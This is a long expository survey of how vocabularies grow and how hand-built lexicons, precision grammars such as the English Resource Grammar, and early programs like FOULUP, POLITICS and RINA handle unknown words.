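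By the same method, English had 544,000 words in 1900 and 597,000 in 1950, and it gained about 8,500 a year between 1950 and 2000. Some of this apparent growth probably comes from changes in which books the collection contains. Pechenick and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (2015), found that scientific writing takes up a growing part of the English data over the 20th century. They also point out that the collection is in effect a library with one copy of each book, so a single prolific author can add words to it whether or not anyone reads them.

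Dictionaries are also a poor guide to when words came into use. The *American Heritage Dictionary* added 2,077 single-word entries in 2000, but over half of them had already passed Michel and colleagues' one-in-a-billion frequency threshold a century earlier.

Dating the birth and death of individual words from book data is harder still. Alexander Petersen and colleagues counted a word as alive from the first to the last year in which its frequency reached a twentieth of its own median, and reported falling birth rates and rising death rates. When Pechenick and colleagues repeated this with English fiction, birth rates also fell, but the death rate for the late 1800s was about 10% if the data ended in 1900 and below 0.001% if they ended in 2000, because words that seem dead turn up again. *Coryphaeus*, the leader of a Greek chorus, kept switching between dead and alive from 1850 on. When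 Pechenick and colleagues instead counted words crossing fixed frequency thresholds from decade to decade, they found continuing turnover. Cunha and Wichmann (2021) found that a similar proportion of words became established in each decade over two centuries of American English.

Old words also look new at the start of any dated corpus, because each has to appear there for a first time. In *Changes in the productivity of word-formation patterns*, Berg (2020) took words from older German texts and checked when each first appeared in his main corpus. Hardly any appeared for the first time after 1700, so he dated words only from then on. He counted a word as new in the decade it first appeared, and drew random samples of four million words per decade to make the decades comparable.

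For four of Berg's five suffixes, 60% to 80% of the new words were hapaxes, as Baayen's measure requires. But many hapaxes were old words that happened to occur only once. With *-tum*, which forms abstract nouns such as *Christentum* ("Christendom"), as many as 60% of the hapaxes in the 19th century were new. With the verb ending *-ieren*, fewer than 20% were. A hapax count is therefore a fair proxy for invention with some affixes and a poor one with others. Berg prefers to divide the number of new words with an affix by the total number of distinct words with that affix in the same period. In one sample from the 1840s, 250 of 1,372 adjectives in *-isch* were new, compared with 3 of 68 nouns in *-nis*.

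Berg's dates also show that patterns for forming words change. Before 1700, *-tum* mostly followed titles, occupations and names for religious believers. By the late 19th century, writers were attaching it to words for animals, personal names and even a number, as in *Löwentum* ("lionhood"), *Wagnertum* and *Fünftum* ("fiveness"). A rule that listed what *-tum* could attach to would therefore have gone out of date, as the word list did.

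In *On hapax legomena and morphological productivity*, Pierrehumbert and Granell (2018) studied 133 affixes in 1.24 billion words of Wikipedia. They drew samples of about three million words and used the hapaxes (words that occur only once in a sample) with each affix to predict how many extremely rare words with that affix the whole corpus contained. The predictions were good, but the usual explanation, that hapaxes tend to be new coinages, was wrong. Few of these hapaxes can have been coined on the spot, since the median one occurred 88 times in the full corpus. Many were proper names or specialist terms such as *interaural* (from the study of hearing). Pierrehumbert and Granell think the method works because it picks out words that only some people know.

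By a rough calculation, the larger a word list is, the more its age matters. Suppose that the 8,500 words arriving each year occur on average ten times per billion running words, which is generous for most of them. One year's arrivals then make up about one running word in 12,000. A list from a million words misses 1.9% of running words, so nearly all of the words it misses are old. But a list from a billion words misses only about one in 1,800, and if nobody updates it for ten years, new words add about one in 1,200. Only the orders of magnitude mean much, because the inputs come from different kinds of text and an occasional new word like *covid* becomes very common.

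A missing word does less harm if its meaning can be worked out from its form. Baayen, Berg and Mohamed (2025), in *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity*, propose measuring productivity by how well a model understands words that were not in its training data. They report a test on Finnish nouns, which have fourteen cases. The model learned to map four-letter sequences to lists of numbers that represent meanings, and identified the right meaning for 64% of 14,577 unseen inflected forms. It did better on classes of noun with many members and many hapaxes (words that occur only once in a corpus). They argue that compounds do not support this kind of generalisation, because their form and meaning are not systematically related.

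## Hand-built lexicons and grammars and their gaps

To analyse a sentence, a program needs information about how each word combines with others and what it contributes to the meaning, whereas a word list records only that the word exists. For decades linguists wrote this information into lexicons by hand, which takes far more work per word than making a list. Such a lexicon can also include a word but not the way a particular sentence uses it.

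### What an engineer writes for one verb

The largest hand-built grammar is probably the English Resource Grammar (ERG), which linguists at Stanford University began in 1994. It is a precision grammar, which means that its builders try to cover grammatical sentences, exclude ungrammatical ones and pair each sentence with an explicit representation of its meaning. A lexical entry in the ERG has four parts. For *charge* in *The prosecutor charged Mark with fraud*, an engineer would write roughly this:

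- an identifier, which distinguishes this *charge* from others with the same spelling
- the spelling, *charge*
- a lexical type, which is a class of words that behave alike grammatically (here, verbs that take a noun phrase and optionally a phrase with *with*)
- a semantic relation, here "accuse", with places for the accuser, the accused and the offence.

The type contains most of the information because it connects the entry to the general rules of the grammar. One rule joins a verb to the complements its type requires, and another joins the result to a subject. The type also determines which phrase fills which role in the verb's meaning. Other rules add endings and form passives, so *charges* and the passive in *Mark was charged with fraud* need no separate entries.

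The parser joins two words or phrases only if their grammatical features are compatible. *Spanish Resource Grammar version 2023* (Zamaraeva, Allegue and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2023) gives an example from a learner of Spanish who wrote *personas famosos* for "famous people". *Personas* is feminine and *famosos* is masculine, so the parser discards the combination.

The verb in *John charged the battery* needs a separate entry from *charge* meaning "accuse", because the two meanings are unrelated. It also allows *The battery charged*, whereas nobody says *The battery destroyed*. According to Laporte (2026), in *Lexicons and grammars for language processing*, it is not clear how to deduce this difference from anything else about the two verbs, so somebody has to record it verb by verb. Nouns need similar care. *Kim arrived Tuesday* is good English and *Kim arrived afternoon* is not, but an ordinary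 dictionary would label *Tuesday* and *afternoon* only as nouns.

### A test on ordinary text

The ERG's developers first built it for conversations about scheduling meetings and for customer emails to online shops. Baldwin, Bender and colleagues (2004), in *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*, wanted to know how it would do on text of all kinds. They drew 20,000 strings at random from the written part of the corpus. (Most strings are sentences, but some are headings, addresses or fragments.)

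At the time, the parser could handle unknown names and numbers but failed on any string containing another word missing from its lexicon. The researchers therefore converted British spellings to American ones and set aside the strings that still contained such words, which left 32% of the sample. The parser found at least one analysis for 57% of the remaining strings, and 83% of the strings it parsed had a correct analysis among the results. Together, these figures mean that the parser produced a correct analysis for about 15% of the original 20,000 strings.

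The 32% figure makes the lexicon look worse than it was. If strings have 20 words each and words occur independently, as in the calculation for the Reuters list, a lexicon that covers 94.5% of running words will have entries for every word in only 0.945^20, or 32%, of the strings. The ERG had about 10,500 entries, 3,000 of them for phrases of several words.

The researchers then examined why some strings failed to parse even though all their words were in the lexicon. Missing lexical entries caused 40% of the failures and missing constructions caused 39%. Another 11% of the strings were garbage, such as ungrammatical text and lists of names. Mistakes in preparing the text, unusual fragments such as *Small world*, and sentences that exceeded the parser's space limit accounted for 4% each.

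Missing entries were the largest cause even after the researchers had filtered out unknown words, because their filter checked only spellings. The lexicon had *table* as a noun but not as a verb, so a sentence about tabling a motion passed the filter and then failed. Fixed phrases such as *off screen* also caused failures, since English normally requires a determiner before a singular noun like *screen*.

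A failure of this kind shows that something is missing but not what. Baldwin, Beavers and colleagues, in *Beauty and the Beast*, describe how they tracked down the gaps by hand. One sentence that failed began *Always exercise gently to begin with, building up gradually*. They split it into clauses and simplified each one until it parsed:

1. *Always exercise gently* failed, and the lexicon turned out to have no entry for *exercise* as a verb without an object.
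2. They replaced *exercise* with *walk*. *Always walk gently* parsed, but *Always walk gently to begin with* did not, so *to begin with* was missing as a fixed phrase.
3. *It builds up* failed as well, because *build up* had no entry as a verb without an object.
4. A later clause contained *there is never any need*, and it parsed once they removed *never*. The lexicon did not allow for this use of the word.

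Every word in the sentence was in the lexicon, but there were still four gaps. The method requires no knowledge of the grammar's code, but it requires an English speaker who can think of good paraphrases and judge them, which the parser could not have done itself.

Baldwin and colleagues concluded that the developers should add words before constructions. New words mostly fit existing types, whereas each new construction needs an analysis that works alongside all the others. The failure rates also support this order. Unknown words ruled out 68% of the sample. The grammar failed to parse 43% of the remaining sentences, and missing constructions accounted for 39% of those failures. Supplying every missing construction would therefore let the grammar parse at most about 5% more of the sample. (The paper gives 12%, apparently because it leaves out the 43%.)

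### Twenty more years of work

The grammar has grown a great deal since that test.

| Version | Lexical entries | Lexical types | Syntactic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 (used in the test) | 10,500 | 600 | 77 |
| 2014 | 38,000 | 1,250 | 210 |
| 2018 | 40,000 | 1,400 | 250 |
| 2024 | 45,000 | 1,400 | 300 |

In *Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution*, Flickinger (2018) compared the 2014 and 2018 versions of the grammar on the same 58,000 sentences, counting those for which an annotator had confirmed a correct analysis. The share rose from 79% to 93% for an essay on open-source software, from 80% to 89% for Wikipedia articles, and from 88% to 93% for the *Wall Street Journal*. It rose only from 92% to 93% for the meeting dialogues, which the developers had started working on early.

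Some of the improvement came from better tools. The annotators of the 2014 version could choose only among the 500 analyses that a statistical model ranked highest, so they sometimes never saw the right one. The parser used then also ran out of time or memory more often, though Flickinger estimates that this affected only one or two percent of sentences in most collections. Since the lexicon grew by only 5% while the number of syntactic rules grew by a fifth, most of the remaining improvement probably came from new constructions and better use of existing words.

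Flickinger (2024), in *Implementing a theory at scale*, reports that the current grammar finds some analysis for 95.9% of 1,993 *Wall Street Journal* sentences, and for 76% of those with 41 to 45 words. These numbers are not directly comparable with the 57% from 2004. The newspaper sentences have been in the developers' own collection since at least 2014, so the developers have had years to fix whatever failed there. Later versions also have a fallback for unknown words, which Peter Adolphs and colleagues described in 2008. A statistical tagger guesses the word's part of speech, and the parser then uses a generic entry for it. This lets the parser analyze a sentence with *florped*, giving the verb a meaning that amounts to "did something called florping to".

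The English Resource Grammar (ERG) covered common constructions early, and the ones still missing are rare. In a collection of 114,000 analysed sentences, 30 of the ERG's 300 syntactic constructions occur fewer than ten times each. Flickinger also ran the grammar on the example sentences from the *Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, an 1,800-page reference work, and it covered 94.7% of the grammatical ones. After thirty years it still had no analysis for *The harder the task, the more she relished it* or *Somebody get me a screwdriver*, though neither would seem odd to a reader. The reference work has gaps too, with nothing on sentences like *All we can do this year is hope for a better candidate*.

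### Why more rules are not enough

Adding a rule to fill a gap in a grammar usually makes the grammar accept phrases that people don't say, too. English speakers say *systems analyst* and *weapons production* but not *flowers garden*. The 2014 version of the ERG had no rule for plural nouns at the front of a compound and listed common cases like *systems* one by one. The 2018 version has such a rule, and 1,055 sentences in the collection use it, but the grammar now also accepts *flowers garden*.

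Rules also multiply the analyses of sentences that were already covered. Take a rule that joins two nouns, or two noun compounds, into a larger compound. The number of ways in which it can group n nouns is

(2k)! / (k! × (k+1)!), where k = n − 1

A compound of two nouns can be grouped in 1 way, three nouns in 2, four in 5 and six in 42. *Hotel wine glass shelf* has five possible structures, and people rule most of them out only because they know about hotels and glasses.

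Instead of adding verbs like *table* one at a time, an engineer could write a rule that turns any noun into a verb. Clark and Clark's collection of such verbs shows that speakers do this all the time. *The waiter saw her duck* already has two readings, one about a bird and one about somebody avoiding a blow. With the new rule, *The waiter saw her soup* also has two, because *soup* can now be something she does. The parser has to consider the verb reading in every sentence containing *soup*, though almost none of them need it.

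In the 2004 test, the ERG gave an average of 64 analyses to strings of 10 to 20 words. On some tourist brochures, coverage rose above 90% after engineers added the missing vocabulary by hand, but strings averaging 13 words had an average of 187 analyses. Baldwin and colleagues suspect that the average was lower in the 2004 test partly because the lexicon lacked some entries. Both averages are small compared with those of grammars that programs extract from annotated text, which can produce thousands or millions of analyses per sentence.

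Each rule added to a grammar slows the parser, even on sentences that don't need the rule. This is because the parser builds up from single words and stores every phrase the rules allow, including the many that end up in no complete analysis. If it reaches its limit before it finds an analysis of the whole sentence, the sentence counts as a failure. The Spanish Resource Grammar, for example, had a reported coverage of 74% on news text, and Zamaraeva and colleagues got 92% with a faster parser, before adding any new analyses. They reparsed only sentences of up to 20 words, which may explain part of the gain, and a sentence counts as covered even if its analysis is wrong.

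A grammar can allow many analyses of a sentence, but it does not rank them. Developers train a statistical model to do that, using sentences for which an annotator has already picked the right analysis. The annotator picks it by answering a short series of questions, each of which eliminates many of the candidates. When the grammar changes, a program reapplies the old answers, and the annotator resolves any choices they leave open. Another option is to keep the grammar small by writing it for one person, as some interfaces that learn from their users do.

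Because the Spanish grammar excludes *personas famosos*, a tutoring program can identify the gender mismatch and explain it to the learner. Dropping the agreement requirement would raise coverage, but the program could no longer identify the mistake. However, the parser returns the same result, no analysis, for a learner's mistake and for a new pattern like *because science* that no engineer has added yet.

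### Keeping a dictionary up to date

People also have to keep updating a lexicon. WordNet, which lexicographers at Princeton University began in 1985, is the most widely used English dictionary for computers. It groups words into sets of synonyms and links these sets by relations such as "is a kind of". According to *OpenGloss* (Bommarito, 2025), Princeton's last downloadable version came out in 2006, and a 2011 update is available only online. Most programs still use the 2006 version, which has *phosphorylation* and *eigenvalue* but not *smartphone*.

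Volunteers took over with Open English Wordnet, a separate copy that they have revised since 2019. The latest edition, from 31 December 2025, has 161,875 words in 120,564 sets of synonyms, including checked proper names, and 135,969 words without those names. Princeton's 2011 version had 159,015 words, so the total has risen by fewer than 3,000. That increase understates the volunteers' work, since they also correct and delete entries, and the total fell by almost 2,000 between the 2021 and 2022 editions. The project's *Downloads* page lists *tablet*, in the sense of a computer, among the new or improved entries for 2022, along with the much older words *automation* and *homework*.

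Bommarito checked the 2006 WordNet against a list of 102,485 words that comes with some versions of Linux and found that WordNet had 37.1% of them. This figure understates WordNet's coverage because the list contains possessives such as *Aaron's* and many inflected forms, which a program can usually trace back to a base form that WordNet has.

Medicine has a much larger lexicon, the National Library of Medicine's *SPECIALIST LEXICON*, but its growth has nearly stopped. It gained 4,686 items between its 2019 and 2020 releases, 1,317 between 2024 and 2025, and 152 between 2025 and 2026. Medical researchers and doctors are certainly still coining terms, so the most likely explanation is that fewer people are adding them to the lexicon. For comparison, the ERG gained about 5,000 entries in the six years to 2024, and Michel and colleagues estimated that English gained 8,500 new words a year.

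Bommarito's own answer was to have a language model write the dictionary. It produced 537,000 definitions for 150,000 words and phrases in 96 hours, for less than $1,000. He reports that the result contains 71.4% of the Linux list, compared with WordNet's 37.1%, but he took about half of his entries from that list, so the comparison is weak evidence of coverage. A second language model, used as a checker, found problems with the narrower terms ("kinds of X") in 53% of sampled entries. Bommarito thinks the checker was often too strict, but human experts have not yet reviewed the entries to settle this. Open English Wordnet accepts automatically generated entries only if a person has checked them.

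### Predicting entries from other resources

Before language models could write dictionaries, researchers tried to fill gaps in precise lexicons by analogy. Baldwin (2007), in *Bootstrapping Deep Lexical Resources*, took the ERG of 2004 and asked whether a program could predict the lexical types of a word from information outside the grammar. His main method worked like this:

1. Describe each word by its contexts in a large corpus, for example which words and parts of speech tend to stand next to it.
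2. Find the nine words with known types whose descriptions are most similar.
3. For each of 110 lexical types, let those nine words decide whether the new word belongs to it.
4. If none of the types applies, assign the most common type for the word's part of speech.

He also predicted a word's type from its spelling, on the theory that words with the same endings behave alike, and from a vote over the types of its synonyms and near relatives in WordNet. To test the methods, he repeatedly hid a tenth of the ERG's 5,675 entries for ordinary nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs and had the program predict their types from the rest.

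The best method based on contexts reached an F-score of 0.64, meaning roughly that a third of its entries were wrong and it missed a third of the right ones. Spelling helped most with adjectives and hardly at all with anything else. The WordNet method did best when Baldwin weighted words by their frequency in the meeting dialogues, but it also proposed 7,307 entries where the grammar had 5,675, so it had more chances to include the common ones. Increasing the corpus from half a million words to 100 million made little difference, except for common adverbs.

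The test was easier because the program already knew each word's part of speech and Baldwin left out types with fewer than ten entries. A wrong entry in a precision grammar also does harm that a missing one doesn't, because it adds false analyses to sentences that used to parse correctly. As a remedy, Baldwin and colleagues had proposed in 2004 that the ERG generate sample sentences for each candidate entry. A person with no training in linguistics could then say whether *much aperitif* sounds right, and a program could pick the type that fits the answers.

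Predictions of this kind suit older words that are missing from the lexicon, which are nearly all the missing words when the lexicon has 10,000 entries. They are much less useful for a word coined last month, which WordNet lacks and which may have appeared in only a handful of sentences. A program has to infer what it can about such a word from the sentence containing it.

### The case for building by hand

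Laporte's paper is a spirited defence of writing grammars by hand. Although he posted it in 2026, its most recent references date from 2008, so it predates modern language models. He acknowledges that the work is slow. ComLex, a lexicon of English verbs, took four years to describe 6,000 verbs, and a dictionary project in Montreal completed 510 French entries in 23 years. But he objects that researchers who dismiss such work as "tedious and time-consuming" rarely compare the quality of the results.

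Laporte's main argument is that linguists can test made-up sentences as well as observe usage. To find out how *abundant* works, a linguist makes up sentences that differ in one respect at a time. *Dolphins are abundant in the bay* and *The bay is abundant with dolphins* are fine, while *Dolphins are abundant with the bay* is not. A corpus seldom contains such a set of contrasts, and it cannot show that an expression is impossible, since acceptable expressions may be missing from it. He gives the example of the French phrase *abonder de* ("to abound in"), which people use but which does not occur in a corpus of 820,000 words.

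Linguists who rely on their own judgements risk describing their own speech instead of the language. Laporte, for example, once cited the French idiom *au petit bonheur la chance* ("haphazardly") as *au petit bonheur de la chance*, the only form he used himself, and the difference was noticed after reviewers had read his article. He suggests that several linguists meet and check one another's judgements, as at least five did for years while building a large lexicon of French verbs. This works, but it again multiplies the labour needed.

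Laporte also argues that programs cannot learn rules for complex structures from examples, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the complexity of the structures. Neural language models have made that claim very hard to defend, but his point about repair holds up better. When a hand-built system makes a mistake, somebody can usually find the entry or rule responsible and change it. Adding the missing entry for *exercise* fixes every sentence with that gap, and rerunning the grammar on the collected sentences shows whether anything else has changed. In a statistical system, more training may not correct a particular mistake and can make other things worse.

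Hand-built grammars also produce consistent data for training other systems. According to Zamaraeva and colleagues, Lin and colleagues used the ERG's analyses in a 2022 study to reduce errors by 35% in a program that turns sentences into representations of meaning.

The argument for handcrafting is perhaps strongest for languages with little written text, where a linguist working with a few speakers can describe constructions that a small corpus would never contain. *The DELPH-IN Grammary* (Bond and Flickinger, 2026) presents 23 grammars of the same type as the ERG, covering 17 languages from eight families. Some of these languages have few other resources. The grammars come from DELPH-IN, an international research network that also has a program that generates a starter grammar from a linguist's description of a language's main features.

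These grammars still depend on a few experts and on software that goes out of date. Work on the Spanish grammar stopped for at least ten years, during which the parser it relied on was no longer supported and the program that analysed its word endings changed. Zamaraeva and her colleagues spent a year getting the grammar to work with current tools and checking its accuracy, and left adding new constructions for later.

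## Programs that guess a new word's meaning from its context

A lexicographer understands some of the sentences that contain a new word before writing its entry, but a program that writes its own entries needs the entry to analyse the sentence and the analysis to write the entry. *The Self-Extending Phrasal Lexicon* (Zernik and Dyer, 1987) calls this the bootstrapping problem. Programs of the 1970s to 1990s got around it by using something more general than the missing entry, such as a description of how events of that kind usually go or a pattern that covers many verbs.

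### FOULUP and story scripts

Richard Granger wrote FOULUP in 1977 as an addition to SAM, a program that processed short news stories. SAM relied on scripts, hand-written descriptions of routine events. The restaurant script, for example, has customers, waitresses and menus, and the customers order before they eat. In the script for car accidents, a vehicle leaves the road and hits an obstruction.

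*The NOMAD System* (Granger, 1983) gives the example of a report that a car had swerved off Route 69 and struck an embankment. SAM had no entry for *embankment*, but its parser expected a noun there, and the script predicted a physical object that would obstruct the car. FOULUP combined these predictions into a dictionary entry, which SAM then used whenever the word appeared in that kind of story. *Towards a Self-Extending Parser* (Carbonell, 1979) describes a less obvious case, *A Rabbit veered off the road and struck a tree*. (Volkswagen sold the Golf as the Rabbit in North America.) According to the script, only self-propelled vehicles veer off roads and hit things, so FOULUP concluded that a Rabbit was one.

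The entry for *embankment* was enough to finish the story, but it would have fitted a lamp post just as well.

Granger later used the same mechanism in NOMAD, which turned hurried messages from Navy ships into database records. For *Enemy scudded bombs at us*, NOMAD first checked whether *scudded* was a misspelling, an abbreviation or an inflected form of a word in its vocabulary. When these checks failed, it inferred the meaning from stored knowledge of what enemies do with weapons and from the preposition, since *at* suggests a different action from *to* or *for*. NOMAD then printed *An enemy ship fired bombs at our ship*, and the sender could accept this or see other interpretations.

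### POLITICS and the MPLA

POLITICS, which Carbonell developed at Yale, interpreted news about international conflicts from a particular ideological standpoint, such as that of a US conservative. One of its inputs was *Russia sent massive arms shipments to the MPLA in Angola*. The program had no entry for *MPLA* and built one in four steps:

1. A word that follows *the* could be a noun, an adjective or an adverb. The next word, *in*, begins a new phrase, and the phrase that began with *to* still needs a noun. So *MPLA* is a noun.
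2. To send something is either to move it to a place or to give it to somebody. The MPLA is therefore a place or an actor, and it is in Angola.
3. POLITICS had a record that Angola was in a civil war. Factions in a civil war want to take power and need weapons to do it. This would explain why somebody wanted the shipment, so the program classified the MPLA as a political faction.
4. Communist countries want to spread their ideology. Arming a faction helps it take over the government, which serves Russia's goal if the faction is communist. So the program recorded the MPLA as a communist faction that wanted to control Angola.

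Carbonell considered the inferences from grammar and the verb quite certain, but the ones from people's goals only reasonable guesses. For example, the MPLA could have been a plateau where Russia was storing weapons to deliver later. To test how the program would recover from a wrong guess, he gave it another sentence: *The Zungabi faction operating from the MPLA plateau received the Soviet weapons*.

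This contradicted the entry in two ways. The MPLA could not be both a faction and a plateau, and somebody else had now received the weapons. POLITICS assumed that the new sentence was true and looked for the faulty inference. It temporarily deleted the result of each inference rule it had used, until the contradictions disappeared. Deleting the conclusion that the MPLA was a faction removed both. The program then checked which other conclusions depended on the deleted one. It transferred the communist ideology and the wish to control Angola to the Zungabi, and redefined the MPLA as a plateau.

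POLITICS could repair the entry because it could trace each part to the rule that had produced it. But the example also shows how easily one sentence could damage a good entry. Carbonell made up the Zungabi for the demonstration. The MPLA is a political movement that has governed Angola since 1975, so the program's first guess was close to the truth, and a false sentence overturned it.

Carbonell called the general method "project and integrate". The program projects onto the unknown word the properties that the rest of the sentence requires, then integrates them with any earlier partial definition and the wider context. A cautious version would make only safe inferences and would need many examples. It would never conclude from the grammar and the verb alone that the MPLA was communist. A bold version guesses as much as it can and corrects the entry when something contradicts it. Carbonell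 favoured guessing boldly while continuing to refine the entry over many examples. POLITICS itself stopped after one example unless it found a contradiction, and it could learn only concrete or proper nouns.

A program often needs more than one example to work out what a verb means. Suppose Johnny threatens to *zorp* Mary unless she hands over a toy. Zorping must be something Mary would dislike, but it could mean hurting her or taking the toy away.

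Carbonell also proposed rules for familiar words used in new senses, which a dictionary lookup would not flag. Suppose a program defines *barrier* as "a physical object that prevents movement" and then reads that import quotas form a barrier to trade. A quota is not a physical object, so the program should copy the definition and relax only the part that fails. It should keep the old sense, because one has to think of a physical barrier to understand *The trade barriers were lifted*. It should add the wider sense to the permanent dictionary only if it meets that sense again. This rule is sensible because people seldom make the same slip of the tongue twice.

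### RINA and the phrasal lexicon

Zernik and Dyer's program RINA modelled a person learning English as a second language. Its teacher could give it example sentences but could not explain grammar or meanings. RINA's lexicon consisted of whole phrases, each with a pattern, a meaning and a presupposition, which was the kind of situation in which people use the phrase. The entries formed a hierarchy, with idioms at the bottom and very general sentence patterns at the top, and there was no separate grammar. The entries were therefore much like constructions.

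In one session the teacher typed *Al Capone went on trial. The judge threw the book at him*. RINA had entries for *throw* and *book*, and the sentence matched its literal pattern for throwing an object at somebody. RINA detected a problem through its script for trials, in which throwing a book at the defendant serves nobody's goals. It printed the literal reading as a question, *He threw a book at him?* The teacher replied "No" and repeated the sentence.

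To work out the pattern, RINA replaced the judge and Capone with slots that any two people could fill, because both were in the story. The story had no book, so RINA kept *the book* as fixed wording. If the teacher had mentioned that the judge was holding a volume of tax law, RINA would have formed a different pattern.

RINA looked for the meaning among the events in the trial script, in which the prosecutor argues, the defendant argues, and the judge either punishes the defendant or does not. The word *at* helped it choose. RINA had a general entry for throwing something *at* people, which implies that they may not be ready to catch it, whereas throwing something *to* them implies cooperation. It therefore inferred a conflict and selected punishment. Its next question was *He punished him severely?*, which was right. Zernik and Dyer report that second-language speakers who read *threw the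 book to him* thought that the judge had acquitted Capone.

At this point the entry applied only to trials. When RINA later read that a professor had thrown the book at a student caught cheating, it matched the professor to the judge and the student to the defendant. It widened the presupposition to any situation where someone in authority decides what to do about a person who has broken a rule.

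In Zernik and Dyer, in *Towards a Self-Extending Lexicon* (1985), each kind of failure leads to a particular change in the entry:

| Sentence | What fails | Change to the entry |
|---|---|---|
| *David took on Goliath* | The known pattern for taking a person somewhere needs a place, and David has no reason to take Goliath anywhere | Start a new phrase with *take* |
| The same sentence | *On* has none of its usual functions | Tie *on* to the noun after it, which produces the learner's error *He took on him* |
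| *David took him on* | *On* comes after the object | Let *on* stand apart from the object |
| *John took on the third question* | A question is not a person | Allow tasks as objects |
| *Her father put his foot down* | Moving a foot serves no goal, and the foot has no role in the story | Make *foot* fixed wording |

When RINA encountered an unknown word, it moved up the hierarchy. It had no entry for *goggled* in *Jenny goggled John to come over*, so it used the general pattern for verbs such as *ask* and *tell* and produced the paraphrase *Jenny told John that he must/can/will come to her*. It inferred that Jenny communicated something, that John was the one who would come, and that his coming was still only a plan. It could not determine whether Jenny had ordered John to come or allowed him to. Even the choice of a communication verb was uncertain, since *Jenny pushed John to come over*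 has the same form.

The general pattern is sometimes wrong. RINA had no entry for *promise*, so it interpreted *John promised Mary to come over* to mean that Mary would come to John. Children make the same mistake. The teacher replied, *No. John promised Mary to come to her place*. Mary cannot come to herself, so RINA inferred that the person who promises is the one who acts. It stored this in its entry for *promise* without changing the general pattern.

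As with POLITICS, one strange or incorrect use could spoil a well-established entry in RINA. Zernik and Dyer pointed this out and thought a solution would need numerical strengths for stored knowledge, as in the neural networks of the time, whereas RINA had only logical statements.

### Unknown words in unification grammars

RINA depended on scripts and goals. Another group of researchers tried to get as much as possible from grammar, using grammars like the English Resource Grammar. Parsers for such grammars compare features by unification, which merges two compatible sets into one. An unknown word can therefore start with an almost empty set of features, and ordinary parsing will add some.

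Kilbury, Naerger and Renz, in *New Lexical Entries for Unknown Words* (1992), show how a parser can infer an unknown word's grammatical features from the German sentence *Die Nelfe schläft* ("the *Nelfe* sleeps"), where *Nelfe* is an invented word. The article *die* can be feminine singular or plural, but the verb *schläft* needs a singular subject, so *Nelfe* must be a feminine singular noun. The grammar had no rules written for unknown words. When lookup failed, the parser just proposed a category for the word, which could be noun, verb, adjective or adverb but not article or conjunction.

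Unification can also give a new word features it should not have. Steven Lytinen and Susan Roberts noticed that when their parser learned *sandwich* from *a sandwich*, it marked the noun as indefinite, because *a* is indefinite and the two words shared their features. A filter could remove the extra features afterwards. Kilbury and colleagues argued that the fault was in the grammar and affected known words too, although nobody normally inspects a known word's features after parsing. They rewrote the rules so that each word shares only the features that belong to it.

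To store a new word, their program finds the general type that fits, such as "noun", and removes everything that the type already supplies. For the invented *Nolf* in *Das Nolf träumt* ("the *Nolf* dreams"), this leaves neuter, singular and nominative. Neuter and singular are properties of the noun, but nominative is the case of a subject, and *das Nolf* could equally be an object in another sentence. A later sentence could therefore conflict with the entry, and the paper does not address how to revise existing entries.

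Barg and Walther's *Processing Unknown Words in HPSG* (1998) focuses on revising what a program has learned about a word. (HPSG is the theory of grammar behind the English Resource Grammar.) In their system, the grammar writer marks particular pieces of information as open to revision, rather than treating a word as simply known or unknown. Each piece can change in only one direction. Some become more specific with further examples. For instance, *im Axon* ("in the axon") shows that *Axon* is not feminine, and *das Axon* later shows that it is neuter. Others, such as the kinds of subject a verb accepts, become more general.

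The main example has three sentences and two unknown words, *Nase* ("nose") and *perzipiert* ("perceives"). From *Die Nase ist ein Sinnesorgan* ("the nose is a sense organ"), the system learns that *Nase* is feminine and names a sense organ. From *Das Ohr perzipiert* ("the ear perceives"), it learns that the verb can be used without an object and that ears can be its subject. In the last sentence, a bunged-up nose perceives the stench. Since only noses get bunged up, the system narrows the meaning of *Nase* from "sense organ" to "nose". It also adds noses to the possible subjects of *perzipiert* and smells to its possible objects.

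The system extends an entry only to cover cases it has seen. It reached the general class "sense organ" for the verb's subjects only because the small hierarchy in the example listed no sense organs besides ears and noses. With a realistic hierarchy, it would also need examples with eyes, tongues and skin as subjects. Barg and Walther admit that needing every case is unrealistic, and that people seem to generalize much sooner. The entry is also too permissive, because the system learned subjects and objects separately and so accepts a sentence in which an ear perceives a stench.

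### How many meanings fit

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the best-known account of how little an example settles about a word's meaning. A linguist studying an unfamiliar language sees a rabbit run past and hears a speaker say *gavagai*. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing will not settle it, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine argued that several translations would remain possible even with all the evidence about what people say and when. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

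The programs had an easier problem than Quine's. One sentence does not show whether an embankment is more like a wall or a tree, but another might. The designers avoided Quine's problem, without solving it, by listing the possible meanings in advance. Their lists included vehicles but left out stranger alternatives, such as stages in the life of a vehicle.

Even when a program chooses from a short list of meanings, a new word's context can leave many possibilities. Hastings and Lytinen (1994), in *Objects, actions, nouns, and verbs*, describe Camille, a program that learned words from news reports about terrorism in Latin America. Camille learned a word by finding its place in a hierarchy of objects and actions, which specified what kinds of things could take part in each action. In *Terrorists destroyed a flarge*, for example, the verb requires a physical target, so a flarge could be any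 kind of physical target, and nothing in the sentence indicates how specific the word is.

Camille chose the most general meaning that fitted a new noun. If it then read *Mary hijacked the flarge*, it could narrow the guess to a vehicle. For a new verb, it chose the most specific meaning. In *Terrorists froobled the headquarters*, the verb could mean any action that can affect a building, and Camille guessed arson because the object of arson has to be a building. When it then read *Joe froobled a pedestrian*, arson no longer fitted, so it changed its guess to robbery, which can happen to people or places.

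Hastings and Lytinen chose these opposite strategies because text almost never shows which uses of a word are wrong. If Camille had started by taking *frooble* to mean "do something to", every later sentence would have fit that meaning, and the guess would never have improved. So the best guess is the one that later examples can most easily prove wrong. Barg and Walther's entries change in the same directions, with nouns becoming narrower and verbs wider, but their system does not guess beyond the examples it has processed.

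### What the tests showed

Most of the evidence for these programs consists of worked examples. Wiemer-Hastings, Graesser and Wiemer-Hastings (1998), in *Inferring the Meaning of Verbs from Context*, point out that neither Granger's early work nor Zernik's was tested on real-world text. NOMAD did process about 4,000 Navy messages, but Granger compiled no success rate. RINA had a little over 200 phrases and could hold only a small number of dialogues. The two papers on unification grammars give no test results.

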